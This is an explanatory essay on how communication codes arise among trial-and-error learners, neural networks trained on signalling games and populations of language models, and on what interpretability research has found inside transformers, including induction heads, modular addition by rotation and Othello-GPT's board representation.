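**Forgetting** weakens old habits directly. In one of the rules that Barrett and Zollman tested, every weight shrinks by a thousandth each time the agent updates it, and the agent judges each payoff against what it has become used to. They illustrate this comparison with a 1928 experiment in which monkeys that usually worked for bananas became less accurate when they got lettuce instead. If an agent is used to a payoff of 0.6, a success counts as +0.4 and a failure as −0.6, so a signal that works only half the time loses weight on average.

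In the three-state game, one version of this forgetting rule left only 0.3% of runs below an 80% success rate, and the mean success rate was 99.5%. But the results depend on the rule's seven adjustable numbers, one of which sets how much of each reward spills over to choices the agent did not make. When the spillover was 20%, the mean success rate was only 82.2%. The two other forgetting rules tested also beat the original rule. Learning with forgetting is still trial and error, but the need to tune it weakens the idea that any simple learner would develop a working code.

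Mutation and drift can free a population from an imperfect code. In the three-state trap, senders do equally well using B or C for state 3, so the proportions are left to chance. If C falls out of use, answering it with act 2 does receivers no harm, and a sender who tries C in state 2 can then succeed. Huttegger points out that, in general, such drift can carry a population out of an imperfect code, whereas selection would bring a population that drifted from a perfect code back to it. Pawlowitsch argued on related grounds that small populations, where chance matters more, will end up with an optimal code.

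A steady supply of mutants also helps large populations reach a working code, but not always. Huttegger and colleagues report that when one of two states is more likely than the other, almost every starting mixture leads close to a perfect code if senders and receivers mutate at the same rate. If receivers mutate much less than senders, some populations still end up with receivers who nearly all ignore the signals. Continued mutation also keeps communication from becoming perfect, because some individuals always use the wrong rule. Mutation is a normal part of adaptive dynamics, and the replicator equation is unusual in leaving it out.

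**Inventing new signals** avoids the problem that every existing signal already has a use. In *Signals*, Skyrms describes a model in which each of the sender's urns also contains a black ball. When the sender draws it, she sends a new signal, and the receiver, who has no habits for it, picks an act at random. If the act succeeds, the new signal joins the others.

Suppose the sender in the three-state trap tries a new signal, D, in state 1. The receiver has a one-in-three chance of choosing act 1. After one success, his new urn holds two balls for act 1 and one for each of the others, so D now works half the time, as often as A does. After a second success, it works three times in five. D can then take over state 1 and leave A for state 2. The agents can escape the trap this way, but this doesn't prove that they always will. New signals also keep arriving, though ever more slowly, so the code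 ends up with extra synonyms. The sender needs no foresight, but unlike in plain trial and error among fixed options, she needs an unlimited stock of signals and the receiver has to recognise a new signal as new.

The strongest result for learners concerns a sequential learning rule that Shearer presented in 2025, which replaces the single draw from an urn with a series of yes-or-no decisions. As a side effect, strengthening one option weakens its rivals, which psychologists call lateral inhibition. Learners who follow this rule provably reach a perfect code in every game with equal numbers of states and signals, even when some states are more common than others. The proof therefore covers both the unequal chances and the larger games in which urn learning fails.

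With a rule this simple, the sufficiency claim still holds for agents with shared interests, but in a narrower form. Some kinds of trial and error always produce a perfect code while others often don't, so the choice of learning rule matters more. Theorists found the better rules by noticing where the urns failed and trying alternatives. Animals that learn by such a rule would most likely have acquired it through natural selection among learners.

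## Do neural networks that must communicate invent anything like a language?

The agents in the urn model keep a separate record for each state and each signal, so what they learn about one state doesn't help them with another. But a person who knows the words "green" and "square" can describe a green square the first time she sees one. Neural networks can also apply what they learn from one input to similar ones, and in 2016 and 2017 researchers began to train them on signalling games in which a message can have several symbols. In this field, called emergent communication, researchers start with networks that have never seen human text and study how closely the resulting codes resemble a language.

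### How two networks learn a code

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual set-up. One network, the sender, takes in an object as a list of numbers and produces a message one symbol at a time from a fixed set of symbols. A second network, the receiver, reads the message. In a discrimination game, the receiver has to pick out the object from among wrong candidates, called distractors. In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees no candidates and has to produce the object's numbers. Both networks start with random parameters, so the first messages mean nothing.

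Discrete symbols are awkward for gradient descent. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the chosen symbol as it was, so the error has no useful slope. One solution is a method called REINFORCE. The sender's output sets a probability for each symbol, and the sender draws its message at random from these probabilities. After the round, each weight changes as follows:

change in weight = step size × reward × slope of the logarithm of the message's probability

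Suppose the sender has a single weight *w* and sends A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At *w* = 0, A and B are equally likely and the slope for A is 0.5. If the sender tries A and earns a reward of 1, a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.05 and raises the probability of A to about 51.2%. If the reward is 0, *w* stays the same. Like the urn rule, this is strictly trial and error. The main difference is that a network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a success with one object also changes what the sender sends for others.

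The other common solution, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the discrete symbol during training with a weighted mixture of symbols, which has a slope. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *ELCC*, point out that researchers can then treat the sender and receiver as one network with a narrow channel in the middle and train it by ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation traces the receiver's error back through the message to calculate changes to the sender's weights. This is closer to what Cziko called instruction. Two experiments with the same game can therefore use different kinds of learning.

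### Talking about noise

Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues published one of the first such games with photographs in 2017. Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt it in *How agents see things* (2018) to find out what the symbols stood for. Both networks see the same two photographs, which always come from different categories, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and picks one. A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, first turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, so information about the categories is available to the sender and receiver.

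Of 100 pairs of agents with different random starting weights, 96 learned to communicate. Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar every two photographs were in each agent's internal representation. In the successful pairs, the sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98) but only weakly with those of the original input (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

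In a harder version of the game, the two agents see different photographs of the same two categories, so the sender might have to signal "beaver" while looking at a different beaver from the one the receiver sees. Only 19 of 100 pairs learned this version. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the best agents from each version on both versions and on inputs made of random numbers. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

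| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents from the harder game did better on noise than on the game they had learned. For more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other input became the target. The symbols apparently marked some difference between the two inputs, as "the taller one" can pick out a person or a lamppost. The agents clearly did not need categories to succeed. But Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents had extracted no information about categories may be slightly too strong, because scores of 72% and 83% on different photographs mean that the symbols depended partly on something that photographs of the same category share.

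### Why a perfect score leaves the code open

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that the discrimination game itself allows codes like those in the noise result, so the result need not be a quirk of these networks. When there are more inputs than messages, some inputs must share a message. They call a code "semantically consistent" if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than two random inputs. Equivalently, the average variance among inputs that share a message must be lower than the variance of all the inputs.

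Take four equally likely inputs, the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, and two messages, A and B. There are three ways to give each message two inputs:

| Inputs for A | Inputs for B | Success at discrimination | Average variance within a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| 0, 10 | 1, 11 | 3/4 | 25 |
| 0, 11 | 1, 10 | 3/4 | 25.25 |

The success rates assume one distractor, drawn independently from the same four numbers. Half the time, the distractor belongs to the other message, and the receiver can identify the target with certainty. Otherwise, both candidates fit the message, and the receiver has to guess. The receiver therefore succeeds 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of the time, whichever numbers share a message.

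In the first code, each number lies 0.5 from the mean of its pair, so the variance is 0.25. In the third code, 0 and 11 lie 5.5 from their mean and 1 and 10 lie 4.5 from theirs, so the variances are 30.25 and 20.25, which average 25.25. All four numbers together have the same variance, so the third code is not semantically consistent.

The third code would be useless in a reconstruction game. If the error is the squared distance from the original, the receiver's best output is the mean of the inputs that share the message, and its average error for that message is the variance of those inputs. With the first code, the receiver outputs 0.5 or 10.5, depending on the message. With the third, it outputs 5.5 whichever message arrives.

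For a discrimination game with one distractor, the best possible success rate for a given code is

1 − ½ × the sum, over all messages, of (probability of the message)²

This formula depends only on how often the sender uses each message, not on the inputs themselves. Using A for 0 alone and B for the other three numbers would lower the success rate to 11/16. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that, with any number of independent distractors, every code that uses all the messages equally often is optimal, no matter which inputs share a message. In the reconstruction game, every optimal code is semantically consistent if the sender can produce at least one semantically consistent code.

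Both results assume that the receiver can learn any rule and that distance between inputs reflects difference in meaning. The standard is also low enough that the second code in the table passes, because 25 is less than 25.25, even though the code isn't sensible. The discrimination result also depends on how the experimenter chooses the distractors, which can build categories into a code or keep them out. The best codes tend to group inputs by category if the distractors always come from a different category than the target, but contain little information about the category if they always come from the same one.

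The theorem allows arbitrary codes but doesn't imply that networks will learn them. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on images of coloured shapes and of handwritten digits, using four-symbol messages drawn from a set of ten symbols. They compared each code with a shuffled version in which each message stood for the same number of images, but the images were assigned at random. On the shapes, the variance among images that shared a message was 48% below the shuffled level after reconstruction training and 18% below it after discrimination training. On the digits, the figures were 64% and 31%. So even the discrimination codes grouped similar images to some extent. One likely reason is that the agents used an image encoder already trained for reconstruction, which probably gave the sender similar representations of similar images from the start.

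The agents trained on reconstruction developed a more sensible code than those trained on discrimination, but they did worse when the receiver had to find a shape among 41 candidates. They succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 62% for the agents trained on discrimination.

### Codes that combine parts

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for compositional codes, in which the meaning of a message follows from its parts and their arrangement. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, A-bot, sees the object, and the other, Q-bot, has a task, such as naming the object's colour and shape. Twice, Q-bot asks a one-symbol question and A-bot gives a one-symbol answer. If Q-bot then names both values correctly, each agent gets a reward of 1, and otherwise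 each gets a reward of −10. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and became nearly perfect on these in every version of the game. The versions differed in the code that formed and how well it worked for the remaining objects.

In the first version, each agent had 64 symbols. A-bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. The agents had no agreed pairs for new objects and succeeded on only 25.6% of them.

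The second version gave Q-bot three symbols and A-bot twelve, one for each attribute and one for each value, but the agents did not use them this way. Q-bot's first question identified the task, and A-bot's two answers together picked out one of the sixteen possible pairs of values. The second answer had no meaning apart from the first. This code worked better for new objects but failed on pairs of values that had not appeared in training.

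Kottur and colleagues then cut A-bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between the two questions. This time the bots developed a compositional code. Q-bot used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style, and A-bot's answer "1" to X always meant blue. Some answers about new objects were still wrong, but even then Q-bot named a colour when the task called for one.

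These restrictions work so well because only a compositional code can work perfectly under them. Suppose Q-bot chooses its two questions from the task alone. Two answers with four possible symbols each make sixteen combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of colour and shape. A perfect code for colour and shape therefore uses every combination, so neither answer can depend on style. If Q-bot also uses one of these questions when it has to name colour and style, the answer to that question can't depend on shape either, so it can depend only on colour. The restrictions don't determine which symbol means blue, so the agents still have to settle that themselves.

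### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse in neural networks, which gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Messages in general tended towards the maximum length.

Suppose three inputs come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the sender has messages of one, two and three symbols. If the most common input gets the shortest message and the rarest gets the longest, the average length is 1.5 symbols. The opposite order averages 2.5. A person would find the second code tiring, but short messages don't improve a network's score unless its training objective rewards brevity. Longer messages also help the receiver. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures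 in neural networks*, explain that *k* symbols allow only *k* messages of one symbol but *k*ⁿ messages of *n* symbols, so long messages can differ more from each other.

Galke and Raviv report that Rita and colleagues corrected the pattern in 2020 by penalising the sender for long messages and training the receiver to work out the meaning as early in the message as possible. The sender then used shorter messages for frequent inputs, as human languages do. Neither change involved frequency, so the researchers had not specified the match between frequency and length in advance, although they had specified the pressure that produced it. The penalty needs care, because other experiments found that a pressure towards least effort can make communication fail altogether.

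### Is the structure missing, or hard to measure?

Kottur and colleagues' results suggest that agents need a compositional code to describe new objects. A 2020 experiment by Chaabouni and others seemed to contradict this. According to Galke and Raviv, all the compositional codes in that experiment worked well for new inputs, but so did codes that scored low on compositionality.

The score was topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two inputs differ and how much their messages differ. In 2022 Conklin and Smith reanalysed the experiment and found that synonyms can lower this score even when every symbol has a fixed meaning. Suppose a sender uses either A or E for "red", C for "square" and D for "circle". A red square might get the message AC and a red circle ED. The objects differ in one attribute, but the messages differ in both symbols, so the score drops. When Conklin and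 Smith allowed for synonyms, compositional structure appeared reliably and did help with new inputs. Galke and Raviv conclude that there was probably no real mismatch between networks and people in this respect.

That conclusion holds for the experiment Conklin and Smith reanalysed, but it can't be extended to all neural codes. Kottur and colleagues identified their first two codes as non-compositional by reading the dialogues, without this score, and those codes also failed on new combinations.

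Reading codes by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) present an algorithm that collects all the messages about images with some property, such as a circle, and finds the positions where the symbol is always the same. It then discards positions that never change in any message. They applied it to populations of ten senders and ten receivers that had learned to discriminate between images, and they report that it found patterns linked to particular properties of the images. Because the algorithm looks for constant symbols, it could miss a sender that alternates between two symbols for "circle", the same kind of variation that distorted the earlier score.

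### New learners as a filter

Languages also have to pass from one generation to the next. The linguist Simon Kirby used a method called iterated learning to study how this changes them. A learner sees some of a teacher's messages, then has to produce messages for every object, including those it saw no message for. The next learner learns from these messages, and so on.

In a language for Kottur and colleagues' 64 objects, each learner might see the messages for only 16. If every object has an arbitrary name, the learner cannot work out the other 48 names and has to make up new ones. But if a message has one symbol each for colour, shape and style, there are only twelve symbols to learn, and four well-chosen objects can show them all. The regular parts of a language therefore pass to the next generation, while the irregular parts keep changing until, by chance, they become regular too. This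 is a form of adaptive dynamics in which the variants are pieces of a language and the more learnable ones spread. Learners don't have to prefer regular languages for their own sake, or even communicate with anyone, for this to happen.

Laboratory experiments with people have found this effect, and Ren and colleagues found it with neural networks in 2020, according to a review by Boldt and Mortensen. A simple way to produce it in networks is to reset an agent to random weights from time to time, so that it has to learn the current code again. Galke and Raviv call this the most reliable way to get compositional codes, and note that resetting some of the agents, or even parts of one agent, is enough. They suggest that agents otherwise stay with the first strategy that works. Urn learners can get stuck with an imperfect code in much the same way.

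Boldt and Mortensen infer that if turnover among learners is enough to explain compositional codes, researchers who experiment with a fixed pair of agents may be looking for the cause in the wrong place, for instance in the size of the networks or in how they process images.

Community size has a less direct effect. Larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages, probably because it is hard to remember a different code for each partner. Networks usually have more than enough memory for this, and Galke and Raviv report that adding more agents did not by itself make their codes more systematic. The effect appeared, at least in part, when researchers gave the agents different learning speeds, and it also appeared when each agent both sent and received messages.

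### Receivers that understand the parts

Resets can favour compositional codes only if learners can learn from parts of messages, which receivers in the standard urn model cannot do. David Freeborn's *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* illustrates this by developing an argument by Travis LaCroix. In the example, a professor is equally likely to be wearing a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and another the colour. The receiver has one urn for each pair of signals, and learns to respond perfectly.

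The colour sender now replaces "red" with a new signal, "rouge". A receiver that understood "dress" would still know that "dress, rouge" means one of two outfits, and would get one bit of information instead of two. But the urn receiver memorised the senders' compositional code as four separate signals, so it gets no information from a pair it has never seen. Half of all messages contain the new signal, so its average falls from two bits to one. The average for a receiver that understood each word would fall only to one and a half.

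Freeborn offers two receivers that avoid this. The "minimalist" has one urn for each single signal. After a success with "red" and "dress", it adds a ball for the right act to both urns. In the long run, the "red" urn has equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the red suit, and the "dress" urn has equal numbers for the red dress and the blue dress. If the receiver pools the two urns and draws a ball, it picks the red dress half the time and each of the wrong outfits a quarter of the time. To do better, it needs a rule that exaggerates differences. One such rule makes the chance of an act proportional to e^(*x*/*T*), where *x* is the act's share of the pooled balls. With *T* at 0.05, the chance of the right act rises from 50% to about 98.7%. In Freeborn's simulation, a receiver with a rule of this type lost only about half a bit of information when the signal changed.

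The "generalist" keeps records for single signals as well as whole messages. It reaches a perfect code as often as the traditional receiver, but how it interprets "rouge" depends on a further choice by the modeller. If it treats every message with the new signal as completely unknown, it loses about one bit of information. If it assumes the new signal is statistically independent of the old ones, it loses half a bit.

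Freeborn considers the objection that such receivers have the solution built in. He replies that they are only more general learners, which could learn other ways of combining signals just as well. This is truer of the generalist than of the minimalist. The minimalist adds up a separate contribution from each signal, so it can't learn to do one thing when two signals match and another when they differ. The generalist can, but its ability to partly interpret a new message comes from the assumption of independence. In both cases the modeller supplies a way of learning that suits compositional codes, but doesn't supply the meaning of any signal.

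Freeborn describes another model, by Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms, that penalises every signal and adds "executive" agents to decide which senders may speak. The penalty discourages unnecessary signals, and each sender usually comes to specialise in one attribute.

### Conventions among language models

Agents that already have a language can also settle on new conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested this with groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model. In each round, two randomly paired agents chose a name from a shared list, such as ten letters of the alphabet. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still came to agree on a single name.

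Some names won more often than others, although all were equally good. This happened even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, because the bias came from their interactions. A large enough minority that always used another name could also shift the whole group towards it.

This is a convention in Lewis's sense, and nobody chose it for the group. But the agents had no hidden state to report, so the names carried no information, and the experiment did not test whether language models would invent a code. The models' weights also stayed fixed. The agents adapted by using their instructions, which listed the recent rounds and the payoffs. They had also learned from human text, which is full of examples of coordination. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about simple learners, as are the experiments with human players. The models, from Meta and Anthropic, date from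 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What had to be added to the task

In these experiments, two networks that had to succeed together usually developed a working code, but the code did not necessarily group similar things, use short messages for common inputs or have reusable parts. An objective based on distance made the code group similar things. Messages for common inputs became short only when length was penalized. Reusable parts sometimes formed without help, but they formed more reliably when the networks had limited memory or few symbols, or when new learners kept joining.

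Some of these additions are less artificial than others. People tire of long words, forget things and die, so a human language faces such pressures without a designer. Providing exactly four symbols for exactly four values has no such natural counterpart. The sufficiency claim therefore holds for communication in these networks, but it holds for language-like structure only if the learners or their circumstances also favour that structure. The origin claim holds only in part, because the experimenters chose the pressures, which in some cases allowed only one kind of code, but the agents still had to settle which symbol would mean what.

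## What do language models learn that their training objective never names?

Unlike the networks in emergent communication, a language model learns from a huge amount of human text. Researchers look inside the trained network to find out what it learned in order to predict the next token.

Some of what language models learn is shallow, such as the fact that "the" often follows "of". But, as with addition, a network can also lower its error by learning about what the text describes. In a written record of a board game, for example, there might be 50 empty squares when the rules allow a move to only 10 of them, all equally likely. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the empty squares has an error of ln 50, or about 3.9, while one that can tell which moves are legal has an error of ln 10, or about 2.3.

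Designers can leave three things unspecified. They may never have asked for the *ability*. They may have asked for it but not specified the *algorithm*, the steps that produce the answer. Or they may not have specified the *representation*, the form in which the network holds the information it works with.

### Reading a network and changing it

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head scores the earlier tokens and copies information from those with high scores. Other units then process each token's list separately. The numbers in the lists, called activations, change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

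In **probing**, researchers train a small separate model to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A probe can recover a good deal even from an untrained network, because the network passes on a scrambled version of its input.

In an **intervention**, researchers change the activations in the middle of a computation and check whether the output changes as they predicted. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component, for example by setting its output to zero. Interventions give stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) compare some components to the human tailbone. A component may have lost its use but become so entangled with the rest of the network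 that the network fails without it. Interventions on a finished network also can't show whether a structure was necessary for learning, so researchers have to intervene during training to find out.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C D A, where the letters can stand for anything. If the pattern repeats, B comes next. Two attention heads in different layers can work this out:

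1. The first head copies into each token's list a record of the token before it. The list for B now includes the information "after A", and the list for C includes "after B".
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer gives a high weight to any earlier token whose record matches A. That token is B.
3. The later head copies B and raises the probability that B comes next.

The later head is called an induction head. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is not a memorised list of common phrases.

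In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers to see whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of it without changing its weights. They measured this ability as the drop in error from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. Early in training, the drop was below 0.15. It grew to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed, and then stayed there. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as it does early on.

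The models' mistakes changed too. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

One-layer models never formed induction heads and hardly improved at learning from context, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single head could combine information about a token and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

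For their largest models, they had no ablations and relied mainly on the timing. They noted that the models might instead have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Later ablations extend the evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of three language models on made-up token sequences with every induction head switched off. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference. This is good evidence that induction heads are essential for artificial sequences in small models, but weaker evidence about ordinary text or the largest models.

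In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explained why a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task forms an induction head. They proved that training can change the weights along only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

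In this case, the designers specified neither the ability nor the algorithm. Both help the model predict the text because names and phrases recur. The architecture also contributes, since attention compares tokens, and a one-layer model trained on the same text with the same objective does not develop the ability.

### Addition by rotation

A network can also find an unexpected algorithm for a task that its designers did specify. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. Each number was an arbitrary token, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

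Nanda and colleagues worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network treats each number as a rotation. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it turns *n* into the angle 2π*kn*/113 and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their angles *x* and *y* with the school formulas

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

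It then compares the resulting angle with the angle of every possible answer. Each answer's score is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, which is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for all others.

The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up each answer's scores. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn of 113. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, it totals about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

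Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the error. Removing everything except these frequencies reduced the error by 70%. Both results would be hard to explain if the network used some other method and the rotations were only the researchers' way of describing it.

The network did not use this method at first. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, did its accuracy on new sums rise to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation "grokking". To see what was happening in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at each stage of training and measured the error on the training sums. While the network relied on memory, the removal made little difference. As it came to rely on rotation, the error rose. They distinguished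 three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | The network learns the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The rotation method builds up, but results on new sums barely improve |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers fade and accuracy on new sums jumps |

The sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would come, and it is still unclear whether researchers can use such hidden progress to predict new abilities.

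Training also included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than rotation does, so weight decay favours rotation. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised. Like the penalty on long messages in the communication games, weight decay was a pressure the researchers supplied. It has nothing to do with trigonometry, but it favoured a trigonometric solution. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which analyses a simpler network, proposes instead that the delay occurs because, once the training error has fallen to a certain level, the network can reduce it further only by learning the right features.

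More than one algorithm can solve the task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers learn a different method for the same sums. They named it "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method of adding rotations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that one network can use several algorithms in parallel. The choice of frequencies is even more arbitrary. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle and leaves every sum correct, so 14 works as well as 15. Like the choice between signals A and B in Lewis's game, the choice of frequency depends on chance features of the starting point and the training sample.

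These networks show that gradient descent can produce a compact, general method that nobody specified, even when memorising the examples would satisfy the objective almost as well. Because they were trained only on sums, they don't show how a general language model adds.

### The board inside an Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show which discs are black or white.

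In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, and its input did not show which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

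Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They trained another copy of the network without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all games. Its error rate on normal games was still 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. Guessing that every square is empty is wrong about 47% of the time. A probe of an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time, which shows how much a probe can recover from a network that has learned nothing. On the trained network, the error fell to 1.7%, but only with a nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares.

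To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors. The network had never seen games that led to such boards, so it could not have memorised the right moves for them.

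The network represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%. This encoding makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so one set of computations can serve every turn. To recover black and white from it, a probe would have to reverse its answer on every other move, which a weighted sum cannot do.

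The researchers could now change a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This produced 0.10 errors per position, about as good as the earlier, more complicated method. Their own categories had made the representation look more complex than it was. A failed probe therefore does not prove that information is absent.

The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, so its internal board does not explain everything it does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut can work. But changing the internal board at this stage still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

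Researchers also disagree about how the network works out the board. In the sceptical view, named after the paper *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the network has no single compact procedure but many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might recognise that a certain move has trapped a disc on one particular square, without using any logic that applies elsewhere. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues instead that models trained on Othello games learn the game's structure and rules and do not merely memorise patterns.

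Besides memorising games or learning a compact set of rules, a network could learn a large collection of local rules. Such a collection can handle games the network has never seen, and it can also produce the board representation found through interventions. The architecture may even favour it, because a transformer with eight layers cannot update the board 60 times in sequence, once after every move, as a person could. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that many local rules may be close to the best solution for this architecture.

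There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it, though nobody specified one. The evidence that it learned a compact algorithm like the one for modular addition is much weaker.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

The difference matters most when a network has to use what it learned for something new. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he knew the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained those orbits and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained like a language model would go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them.

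Vafa and colleagues simulated planetary orbits in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then briefly trained the same network to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

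The network predicted forces poorly for our own solar system. On a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The program found the correct law when the researchers applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

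Part of the failure may come from the orbits used for training. In these simulations, the planets do not pull on each other, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network therefore barely needs the planet's mass to predict its path, but does need it to calculate the force. But that would not explain why the formulas made so little sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the same problem, describes the cause of the failure as unclear and makes it the central question. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier system that did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture.

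Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a small number of examples and checked their answers on other games. A network that relies on the board position should give the same answer to two different games that end in the same position. Out of a perfect score of 1 on this measure, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Othello training improved the scores of four other kinds of network, but it made all five worse at giving different answers for different boards.

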